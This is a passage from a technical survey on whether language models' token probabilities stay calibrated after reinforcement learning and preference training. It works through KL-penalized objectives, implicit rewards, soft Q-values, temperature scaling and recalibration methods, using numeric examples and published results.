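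Random sampling is another source of error. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, confirm that an ideal update preserves the odds among equally rewarded responses. Real updates use a limited number of samples, so some responses gain probability by chance, and the next round of training then draws its samples from the altered policy. They prove that, under certain conditions, this narrows the distribution on average even if every response earns the same reward. In their experiments, the distribution also narrowed when every response earned −1, although this penalizes the likeliest responses most often and so might be expected to spread the probability out.

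Their remedy is a penalty that compares the policy with the reference model only within the set of correct responses. The policy can then move probability from wrong answers to right ones without penalty, and is penalized only for changing the relative probabilities of the right ones. This is meant to bring the trained policy close to the filtered model. In experiments on mathematics problems with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the penalty allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved a similar amount of variety.

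### Training without the penalty

The Bayesian interpretation does not apply to the many RLVR runs that set $\beta$ to zero, because the exponent $r/\beta$ is undefined and the objective no longer includes a prior.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) offer a partial reply in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. Training starts at the base model and seldom runs to convergence, so the policy usually stays close to the base model even without an explicit penalty. They therefore consider the penalized objective a reasonable model of actual training.

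Closeness alone does not make the result a posterior. Under plain reward maximization, the slope for an answer's logit is $q_a(r_a - J)$, which includes the answer's own probability, $q_a$. On the question that accepts both A and B, where the three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average reward $J$ is 0.9. The slope is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B, so the first update favours A over B, although they earn the same reward. The best policy under a penalty would have kept their odds at two to one. A policy trained without a penalty might resemble some posterior for a while, but there is no setting from which to work out which one.

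### Objectives that aim at a chosen distribution

If training matches a target distribution, developers can try to choose a target whose probabilities are meaningful, for example by changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare responses by just enough to offset their lower probability under the reference model. For the question that accepts A and B, they would add $\beta\log(0.6/0.3)$, or 0.07 for $\beta = 0.1$, to the reward for B. The best policy then gives A and B equal probability, so its probabilities reflect the number of good responses instead of the base model's probabilities. With this change, many runs on the task with the integers 1 and 2 produced the two numbers about equally often.

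*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) generalizes the idea. If the reward is $\beta\log(p(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ for some desired distribution $p$, the exponential turns it into the ratio $p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model cancels, and the best policy is $p$. This requires knowing $p$ in advance. For cases where the correct frequencies are known, *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each answer occurs among sampled responses and rewards the model for matching those frequencies. This would suit a request to toss a fair coin, but not a question whose answer nobody knows.

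Another way is to minimize the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi)$, where $p_*$ is the filtered model. Dymetman recommends this because the reverse divergence is infinite for any policy that ever produces an invalid response. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, for such targets in general, minimizing the forward divergence is the same as training with log loss on samples from the target. The probabilities therefore become predictions again, of how often the base model would write each response if a checker removed its mistakes.

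Methods based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) aim to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. They treat the reward of a finished text as an amount of flow, and require the flow into each unfinished text to equal the flow out of it. FlowRL applies the approach to reinforcement learning. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, object that flow-based methods typically need extra networks or special training procedures, and they propose a simpler route to the same target. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability. This changes the slope for an answer's logit from $q_a(r_a - J)$ to

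$$r_a - q_a\sum_k r_k$$

which is zero when $q_a$ equals the answer's share of the total reward.

In the running example, the average rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1, so the method settles on those probabilities. If a policy starts at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the slope for A is −0.2, and the probability of A falls towards 0.6. In this case, the method would produce probabilities that match the true chances using an ordinary correctness reward, which neither plain reward maximization nor the KL-penalized objective does.

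The result depends on how the method is implemented. Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in a small group of samples. In a group of eight, an answer with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear 43% of the time, and an answer that does not appear cannot be rewarded. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, the total gap between the learned and target distributions was 0.003 with their method and 0.028 with both FlowRL and GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares each reward with the average of its group. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. FlowRL and GRPO had identical scores on both grids, even though FlowRL is meant to avoid collapse, so the test is weak evidence of how well FlowRL can work.

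Even a perfect reward-proportional policy gives each answer's chance of being right only if the reward measures correctness and the answers' chances add up to 1. If A and B are both always right, each gets a probability of 0.5. If the three answers are right only 6%, 3% and 1% of the time, the policy still gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because its probabilities depend only on the ratios between rewards. They therefore also depend on where the reward's zero point is set. Adding 1 to every reward in the running example would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275, whereas it would leave the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged.

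## The view that they encode expected reward

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Anyone who knows the policy, the reference model and $\beta$ can reverse this calculation to find the rewards. On this view, a trained model's probabilities encode each response's expected reward. If the reward is for correct answers, the expected reward is the chance that the response is correct. DPO uses this relation for whole responses, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) extends it to single tokens.

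### From probabilities back to chances

Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of the response. The second term has the same value for every response to a prompt, so the gap between two implicit rewards equals the gap between the two rewards. (Rafailov and colleagues print the exponent in the best policy as $r$ and the last term here as $-Z$. These are misprints, since their other equations require $r/\beta$ and $+\beta\log Z$.)

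The table applies this to the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, where each answer's reference probability is also its chance of being right. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability.

| Answer | Reference | Best policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9746 | 0.485 | 0.0485 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0243 | −2.515 | −0.2515 |
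| C | 0.1 | 0.0011 | −4.515 | −0.4515 |

The log-ratios of A and B differ by 3.0. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.3, which is exactly how much more often A is right than B. For B and C the difference is 2.0, which gives 0.2.

Exactly one of the three answers is right on each question, so their chances of being right must add up to 1. The implicit rewards add up to −0.6545, so the missing constant is (1 + 0.6545) / 3, or 0.5515. Adding it to each implicit reward gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

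The recovered chances come from the reward, even though the reference model in this example already had them right. If the reference model had instead put 0.3 on A and 0.6 on B, the best policy would give the three answers probabilities of 0.908, 0.090 and 0.002. The log-ratios of A and B would still differ by 3.0, and the same calculation would still give chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The policy's probability for A is not enough to determine how often A is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and the policy gives the first answer 0.975. If the reference model also gave it 0.975, both log-ratios are zero and each answer is right half of the time. If the reference model gave it 0.5, the log-ratios differ by 3.66 and the first answer is right 68% of the time.

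A rare wording of an answer has a low raw probability even when the answer is certainly correct. The log-ratio also removes this effect of wording. Under the best policy, equally rewarded responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so all wordings that earn the same reward have the same log-ratio. Summing the answer's probability over those wordings under each model and then taking the log-ratio gives the same value.

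### Giving every token a value

A reward for a correct answer usually comes only at the last token, but the model has to choose all the tokens before it. Rafailov and colleagues therefore assign a value to every token. They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had done.

Reinforcement learning assigns each action a Q-value, the total reward to expect after taking it. A soft Q-value also accounts for the cost of moving away from the reference model. For a state $s$, a token $a$ and the resulting state $s'$, the best policy's soft Q-values satisfy

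$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s) + V^*(s')$$

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. It adds the reward for the token, a term that is more negative the less likely the reference model was to write the token, and the soft value $V^*$ of the resulting text. The soft value is the highest expected reward, after subtracting KL penalties, that the model can get from that point on. It is zero after the last token, so we can calculate all the values by working backwards from the ends of the possible responses.

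The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

This is a softmax over $Q^*/\beta$, and a language model's probabilities are a softmax over its logits. At temperature 1, $\beta$ times a logit can therefore serve as the token's soft Q-value. Adding the same number to every logit at one position doesn't change the probabilities, so they determine the Q-values only up to an added constant at each position.

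A small example shows how the values pass from the end of a response to its beginning. Suppose a model writes two tokens, first a method (X or Y) and then an answer. The reference model picks each method half the time. After X, it writes a right answer (reward 1) half the time and a wrong one (reward 0) otherwise. After Y, it always writes the same partly right answer (reward 0.5). Both methods therefore have an average reward of 0.5 under the reference model.

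Now suppose the policy learns which answer after X is right, with $\beta = 0.1$. It will almost always write that answer, so its expected reward after X is nearly 1. Raising the answer's probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 incurs a penalty of about 0.07, which makes the soft value after X 0.931. The soft value after Y is 0.5, so the best policy picks X 98.7% of the time. The soft Q-value of an early token therefore depends on how the policy will continue, and can be far from the success rate of the reference model's continuations.

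### The implicit reward of a token

Combining the last equations gives the token-level version of the implicit reward:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is its reward plus the soft value after it, minus the soft value before it. When we add up the implicit rewards of all the tokens in a response, each intermediate soft value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt. In the example with methods X and Y, the soft value of the prompt is 0.863.

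| Response | Method token | Answer token | Total | Total + 0.863 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, right answer | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.137 | 1 |
| X, wrong answer | 0.068 | −0.931 | −0.863 | 0 |
| Y | −0.363 | 0 | −0.363 | 0.5 |

The last column reproduces the rewards. The two middle columns show where each response gained or lost value. In the second row, the wrong answer after X lowers the value, while for Y the choice of method lowers it.

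DPO learns from comparisons between whole responses to the same prompt, so the soft value of the prompt cancels. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can nevertheless learn which tokens deserve credit, and they show summaries in which the tokens that state something false have low implicit rewards. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies this by scoring unfinished responses with a DPO model's implicit rewards and abandoning the weak ones.

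### What the probabilities leave open

Suppose a developer pays the model a bonus of 0.3 for choosing method X and takes the 0.3 back when it writes the answer. Every complete response earns what it earned before, so the best policy is the same. This is an instance of potential-based shaping. In general, one can pick any function $\Phi$ of the text so far and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

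without changing the best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The implicit reward is itself a shaped version of the real one, with $V^*$ as $\Phi$. In the table, choosing X has an implicit reward of 0.068 although the checker gave nothing for that token.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one. Their proof works backwards from the ends of the possible responses. If two reward functions differ, there is a place where they differ but agree on everything that can follow. The future values there are equal, so the Q-values must differ. The proof relies on the fact that a growing text never returns to an earlier state. The model's probabilities still do not determine a unique reward, because they determine the Q-values only up to a shift at each position. Shaping the reward shifts all the Q-values at a position by the same amount,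 so the probabilities are compatible with every shaped version of the reward.

For whole responses, the constant $\beta\log Z$ remains unknown, which matters for anyone who wants a measure of confidence. Suppose two questions can each have more than one acceptable answer. On the first, answer A has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable and answer B has a 0.6 chance. On the second, the chances are 0.4 and 0.1. If A and B are the only answers and the reference probabilities are the same on both questions, the best policy's probabilities are also the same, because the gap is 0.3 in both cases. The log-ratios rank A above B on each question, but they cannot be used to tell that each answer is far more likely to be acceptable on the first question than on the second. ECE and AUROC, as researchers usually compute them, test such comparisons between questions.

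In the running example, the constant followed from the requirement that the three chances add up to 1. An open-ended mathematics problem has no short list of candidate answers, so the same step would require the log-ratio of every answer the model might give. In principle, one response with a known reward would be enough. For example, a blank response always earns 0, so its implicit reward equals $-\beta\log Z$, provided training has brought even this unlikely response to its best probability.

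The missing constant also makes the sign of an implicit reward a poor guide to whether a response is good. In the running example, B is right 30% of the time but has an implicit reward of −0.25. The average implicit reward over the reference model's responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so the average implicit reward of those responses has to fall below zero.

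### Every language model is a Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues show that any logits are optimal soft Q-values for some reward function. To find that function, we subtract the soft value of the next state and the reference term from each Q-value. This works for a well-trained model, a model that reinforcement learning has damaged, and a network with random weights. The result is the strongest reason for caution about this view, though the paper presents it as a strength of the theory. Because the claim that logits are soft Q-values is true of every model, we can't use it to predict anything about a particular one. We can test only the further claim that they are Q-values for the reward used in training.

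Later work applies the same reading to models that have had no reinforcement learning. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. One method assumes that the expert chooses actions by a softmax over Q-values, and looks for the Q-values that make the observed choices most probable. If the expert is whoever wrote the training text, this is the same task as minimizing log loss, so a base model's logits are already a solution.

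Li and colleagues use the soft Bellman equation to extract what they call an "endogenous reward" from these logits. For a whole response, this reward equals the response's log probability times a weight $\alpha$, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. In one benchmark, it identified the better of two responses about as often as the best purpose-trained reward model in the comparison (70.2% against 70.1%).

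In the running example, though, this reward is just the base model's frequency on another scale. With $\alpha = 1$, A's reward is 0.69 higher than B's, because A is twice as probable and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. B's reward is 1.10 higher than C's. The real gaps in correctness are 0.3 between A and B and 0.2 between B and C, so the reward gap between B and C should be the smaller one, but no choice of $\alpha$ makes it smaller.

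Reading a base model as a store of expected reward thus depends on an assumption about writers. Li and colleagues assume that the expert maximizes some true reward plus a bonus for randomness. But people write for many purposes and are sometimes mistaken, so they need not be maximizing truth in this way. The method gives a common misconception a high reward because many people repeat it. Li and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on such a reward could strengthen a model's existing biases. They also concede that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward, so their guarantee concerns comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. It holds to the extent that the model's log probabilities are close to the expert's.

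They also prove that training on the endogenous reward improves a worst-case bound on the loss of true reward, which then grows in proportion to the length of the response instead of its square. But a policy that fully maximizes this reward always writes the response that the base model found most probable. In the running example, it would always answer A, as it would under an ordinary reward for correctness, but here only because the base model already favoured A. According to Li and colleagues, a second round of the procedure brings no further improvement.

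*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equations from the chain rule of probability, without assuming any maximization. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score $R$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^R$. The best policy under a KL penalty has this form, with $R = r/\beta + \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Blondel and colleagues split the score into rewards for single tokens and prove that each set of these rewards corresponds to exactly one set of next-token logits. Each logit is the token's reward plus the soft value of the text that follows, as in the soft Bellman equation with $\beta = 1$. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) had defined an energy function using the fact that adding a constant to all the next-token logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

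Their result explains how next-token probabilities can contain information about the end of a response. The soft value of a prompt is the logarithm of the sum of $e^R$ over all possible complete responses. The right logits therefore in effect reflect every continuation, although the model writes only one token at a time. Calculating rewards from logits takes little computation, but calculating logits from rewards takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the response, so training has to approximate the logits.

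The correspondence is exact only if the model can represent any function of the text. Blondel and colleagues confirmed it on models small enough to sum over all responses. For a real network, they prove that the KL divergence from the intended distribution is at most $2T$ times the largest error in any logit, where $T$ is the maximum length. With 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, this bound is 20, which guarantees very little.

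Prediction and reward maximization can produce the same kind of logits, and one cannot tell them apart from the mathematics of soft Q-values. Interpreting logits as soft Q-values is more informative after RLVR than after pretraining because developers know the reward they used and can compare it with the reward that the probabilities imply.

### What the recovery requires

The trained model's logits are not enough for the calculation, because the soft Q-value contains the reference model's log probability as well as the reward, and the two can't be separated using the trained model alone. In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, the Q-values of A and B differ by 0.37, of which 0.3 comes from the reward and 0.07 from the reference model's preference for A. With $\beta = 1$, they differ by 0.99, of which 0.69 comes from the reference model.

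The calculation also needs the right value of $\beta$, in the units of the reward. Suppose the true value is 0.1. If an analyst assumes 0.2, the recovered chances are 0.87, 0.27 and −0.13, and the analyst can tell from the negative value that something is wrong. If the analyst assumes 0.05, the recovered chances are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, which are also wrong but look plausible.

Training must also come close to the best policy. Early in a run with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy might give the three answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The recovery calculation turns these into chances of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so it misses the difference between B and C. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference model, the calculation gives each answer a chance of one third. The probabilities alone don't show how far training has got.

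A small $\beta$ makes this condition hard to meet. With $\beta = 0.005$, the best policy would make A more than $10^{26}$ times as likely as B. Long before B became that rare, it would stop appearing in training samples, and the reward could no longer correct its probability. Even with $\beta = 0.1$, C appears about once in 900 responses. Someone who estimates its answer share from 1,000 samples has a one in three chance of seeing no C, in which case they can't compute its log-ratio.

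Even if all these conditions hold, the result is the expected value of whatever the developers rewarded. After RLHF, it is a difference between reward model scores, which mix correctness with anything else people liked about the responses.

Where developers use no KL penalty, as in many RLVR runs, there is no $\beta$ to multiply the log-ratio by. The log-ratios need not even put the answers in the right order, as the running example shows. Under plain reward maximization, the slope for an answer's logit, $q_a(r_a - J)$, starts at 0.084 for A, −0.048 for B and −0.036 for C. B's logit falls more than C's because the policy gives B more often, even though B is right 30% of the time and C only 10%. After the first update, C therefore has a higher log-ratio than B. With small, exact updates to the three logits, further training never reverses this order.

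## The view that a distorted confidence remains

Recovering expected reward from a policy's probabilities requires the right β and a nearly complete optimization. A more modest view is that pretraining gave the model informative confidence, which later training inflated in a regular way. If so, we can measure the inflation on questions with known answers and correct for it on new questions.

The HotpotQA model described earlier fits this view, since its answer-token probabilities were far too high but still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

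### One temperature for an RLHF model

The best-known evidence is in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They first tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They labeled the options with letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, where each answer is a single token and its probability can't be split among different wordings. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, so even a base model's confidence was most reliable as a comparison between concrete options.

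Kadavath and colleagues then ran what they called a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. The result is more convincing because they used the same temperature for all three instead of fitting one to each. They also cited a test of gender bias in which RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature. But they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

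A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed similar damage in a much more capable model. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. These values count all four options for each question, so they aren't comparable with an ECE for the chosen answer alone. The increase could mean that the probabilities lost information or only that their scale changed.

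*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes calibration as generally worse after post-training, and attributes part of the decline to the conversational format. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, so a single temperature cannot correct their confidence in both cases.

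### When a single temperature can work

Dividing all logits by $T$ divides the log-odds between any two answers by $T$. The right temperature therefore recovers the original probabilities exactly if training multiplied all the log-odds by the same number. Suppose training raised every probability in the running example to the power 2.5 and rescaled the results. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2.5 would restore the original values.

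The best policy under a KL penalty instead adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, to the reference model's log-odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds of A to B rise from 0.69 to 3.69, and a temperature of about 5.3 restores them. The log-odds of B to C rise from 1.10 to 3.10, and a temperature of about 2.8 restores them, so no single temperature restores both. A temperature of 4.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.26 and 0.13, which is correct only for A. An ECE that counts only the chosen answer would not detect the errors for B and C.

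For the best policy under a KL penalty, one temperature is exact only if the reward has the form

$$r(y) = \beta\,(T-1)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \text{constant}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $T = 2.5$, A's reward would have to exceed B's by 0.10, and B's would have to exceed C's by 0.16. The actual differences in the running example are 0.3 and 0.2. There is no general reason to expect a reward for correctness to follow the logarithm of the reference probability.

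Even so, a single temperature can come close. The table shows questions with two possible answers, where the reference model gives the better answer a probability equal to its chance of being right. The trained probabilities are those of the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Chance of being right | Trained probability | Temperature needed | Result with T = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 5.9 | 0.63 |
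| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 5.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999994 | 3.1 | 0.96 |

The required temperatures differ by almost a factor of two, but a single compromise temperature brings every result within about 0.03 of the truth. Several kinds of distortion could therefore produce a result like the one Kadavath and colleagues found.

Without a KL penalty, a temperature fits less well, but the order of the questions can still survive. Let $p$ be the better answer's chance of being right and $d$ its log-odds under the policy. With small, exact updates on each question separately, the slope given earlier for plain reward maximization leads to

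$$d + \sinh d = d_0 + \sinh d_0 + (2p-1)\,t$$

where $d_0$ is the starting value of $d$ and $t$ is the amount of training. If the base model is calibrated, everything on the right increases with $p$, so the question with the higher chance keeps the higher probability however long training lasts. At $t = 100$, a question with a chance of 0.6 has a probability of 0.972 and one with a chance of 0.9 has 0.994. Restoring them takes temperatures of 8.7 and 2.3, so the correction has to be a more flexible curve.

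This result assumes that every question gets the same amount of training. If the question with a chance of 0.6 gets ten times as much as the other, its probability rises to 0.997, above the other's 0.994. No correction based only on the probability could then restore their original order. Real networks also share weights between questions, so training on one changes the answers to others.

### Why a low calibration error is not enough

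Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function from confidence to accuracy that best fits a set of labelled answers. *BAS* (2026) applied it to five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) typically fell from between 60% and 90% to a few percent. The paper's decision-theoretic score for confidence also improved, but often only from strongly negative values to nearly zero. For Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from −2.97 to 0.02.

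Giving every answer the same confidence can also produce a low ECE, so a low ECE after such a correction doesn't show that the model's original confidence was informative. An AUROC well above 0.5 in a poorly calibrated model is better evidence, and *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports this combination in five open models. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the paper measured confidence by the probability of the model's answer. For open-ended questions, it used the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. Averaged over seven tasks, the models' AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.81, and their ECEs were between 0.11 and 0.26.

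These figures show that the output probabilities still carry information about correctness, but some of that information could have come from later training rather than pretraining.

### Corrections with more freedom

A single temperature treats all tokens alike, although many tokens in a response have little to do with the answer. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a small network that uses the language model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits, to set a temperature for each token. They trained the network on general instructions and responses unrelated to their tests. The training loss favoured high confidence where the model's most likely token matched the response and pushed the probabilities towards equality where it did not. All logits at a position share one temperature,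 so the order of the possible next tokens stays the same.

For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an RLHF model, ECE on MMLU was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with the adaptive method. The single temperature probably helped so little because it was fitted to whole responses, whereas Kadavath and colleagues looked only at answer letters. The adaptive method wasn't always much better. On TriviaQA, it lowered the ECE of Qwen-7b-Chat only from 0.272 to 0.254. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on the same questions, the two methods gave nearly equal ECEs, and the single temperature gave the better Brier score.

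Another approach is to retrain the model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the damage to preference collapse, in which training on pairs of responses makes a model favour one response more strongly than people do. This tendency carries over to the options in multiple-choice questions. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished model with log loss on the correct answers to 3,000 such questions. They tested it on 2,000 further questions from the same three datasets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, which they had not used in training. The table gives the ECE of the chosen answer.

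| Model | Same datasets: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

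A single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error on the original datasets. Fine-tuning did better on those datasets for every model, but not on ARC-Challenge for the first two models. Fine-tuning also slightly raised accuracy.

In the theory of Xiao and colleagues, the critical threshold is the accuracy of the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning that it can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy, while a model above it must retain some calibration error. They place most preference-trained models below the threshold. A variant of their method that also trains on the text of the questions raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B from 62% to 83% on the original datasets, but left an ECE of 0.090. They interpret this as a move above the threshold.

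The threshold depends on the network and the training method, and they concede that nobody knows how to calculate it. The theory also doesn't limit corrections made outside the network. Software can assign every chosen answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy, which gives the chosen answers an ECE of zero whatever that accuracy is. Above the threshold, the network might be unable to produce such numbers itself.

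Correcting a model's confidence by fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the old confidence survived than correcting it with a temperature, because training with log loss on correct answers can teach a model new confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B after its reinforcement learning, using correct solutions sampled from the model for the open-ended tasks. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. A single temperature can't change the AUROC on questions with two options, so the fine-tuning did more than rescale the model's confidence.

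### Using the base model as the standard

If the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities can replace labelled answers for recalibrating the trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, chose the temperature that brings the trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions. They found that using all the questions to choose the temperature makes the trained model underconfident, because the two models sometimes prefer different answers.

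Suppose a question has two options, and the trained model prefers A while the base model gives A only 0.4. Any finite temperature leaves A above 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives both options 0.5. Such questions pull the overall temperature upwards. (Luo and colleagues claim that with $k$ options, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the trained model's choice less than $1/k$. With more than two options, this can fail if the base model's favourite is the trained model's close second choice.)

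They therefore used only the questions on which both models choose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU, this reduced ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for a temperature fitted to labelled answers. It also reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%, using a pretrained Gemma model as the standard. *SupportCal* (2026) also fits one temperature to the model's own base model, but gives some samples more weight than others.

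*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to open-ended questions. In one version, the base model reads the trained model's answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. In the other, a linear function converts the trained model's final hidden states into an approximation of the base model's. Tan and colleagues fitted this function without information about which answers were correct.

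For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 with the base model and 0.039 with the linear function. The result for the linear function is the best evidence that post-training distorts confidence without removing it, because a simple function of the trained network's own state almost reproduces the base model's confidence. The results were much worse on other datasets. On SQuAD, another set of factual questions, ECE fell only from 0.526 to 0.296 and 0.313 respectively. A single temperature fitted to labelled answers gave a lower ECE than both versions in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that the base model's probabilities were often a poor standard. Tan and colleagues also found that Olmo 2 was worse calibrated than its base model after each stage of post-training they examined, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of miscalibration.

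*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the approach failed for five Qwen3 reasoning models. Confidence from the base model performed poorly compared with agreement among the reasoning model's own samples. One possible reason is that the base model's confidence reflects the base model's accuracy rather than the trained model's. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the trained model is right 70% of the time and the base model 20%. Confidence copied from a perfectly calibrated base model will then be 0.15 too low on average. This gap grows as training teaches the model to solve more problems that the base model cannot.

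### Asking the model for its confidence

Researchers can also look for surviving confidence by asking the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared models' stated confidence with how often they gave each answer, estimated from ten samples per question because many companies did not reveal token probabilities. The paper tested five RLHF-trained models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

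Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.078 for answer shares and 0.024 for stated confidence. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, helped. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on the science questions was 0.056, against 0.219 for answer shares. But when Claude 1 made one guess on the science questions, its stated confidence had a higher ECE than its answer shares, 0.265 against 0.216. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence on TriviaQA had a lower ECE than its answer shares, but was less useful for deciding which answers to discard.

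The advantage mostly remained after Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to each kind of confidence. This part of the comparison is less fair than it looks, because their temperature scaling cannot correct answer shares when they are most confident. If all ten samples agree, the estimated probabilities are 1 for one answer and 0 for the rest, and the paper's formula leaves those values unchanged.

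A model may retain useful confidence that its answer shares do not show if it can state a better estimate than those shares give. The objection is that training also rewards how a model expresses confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to responses and evaluated them with reward models. When two copies of a response differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected the response. On a multiple-choice test, models trained with RLHF or DPO also stated mostly high confidence, while the same models before this training used a wider range. If a model gives almost every answer a 9 or 10 out of 10, no rescaling can separate the answers that share a score.

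Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On grade-school mathematics, this lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The other changes the reward to

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

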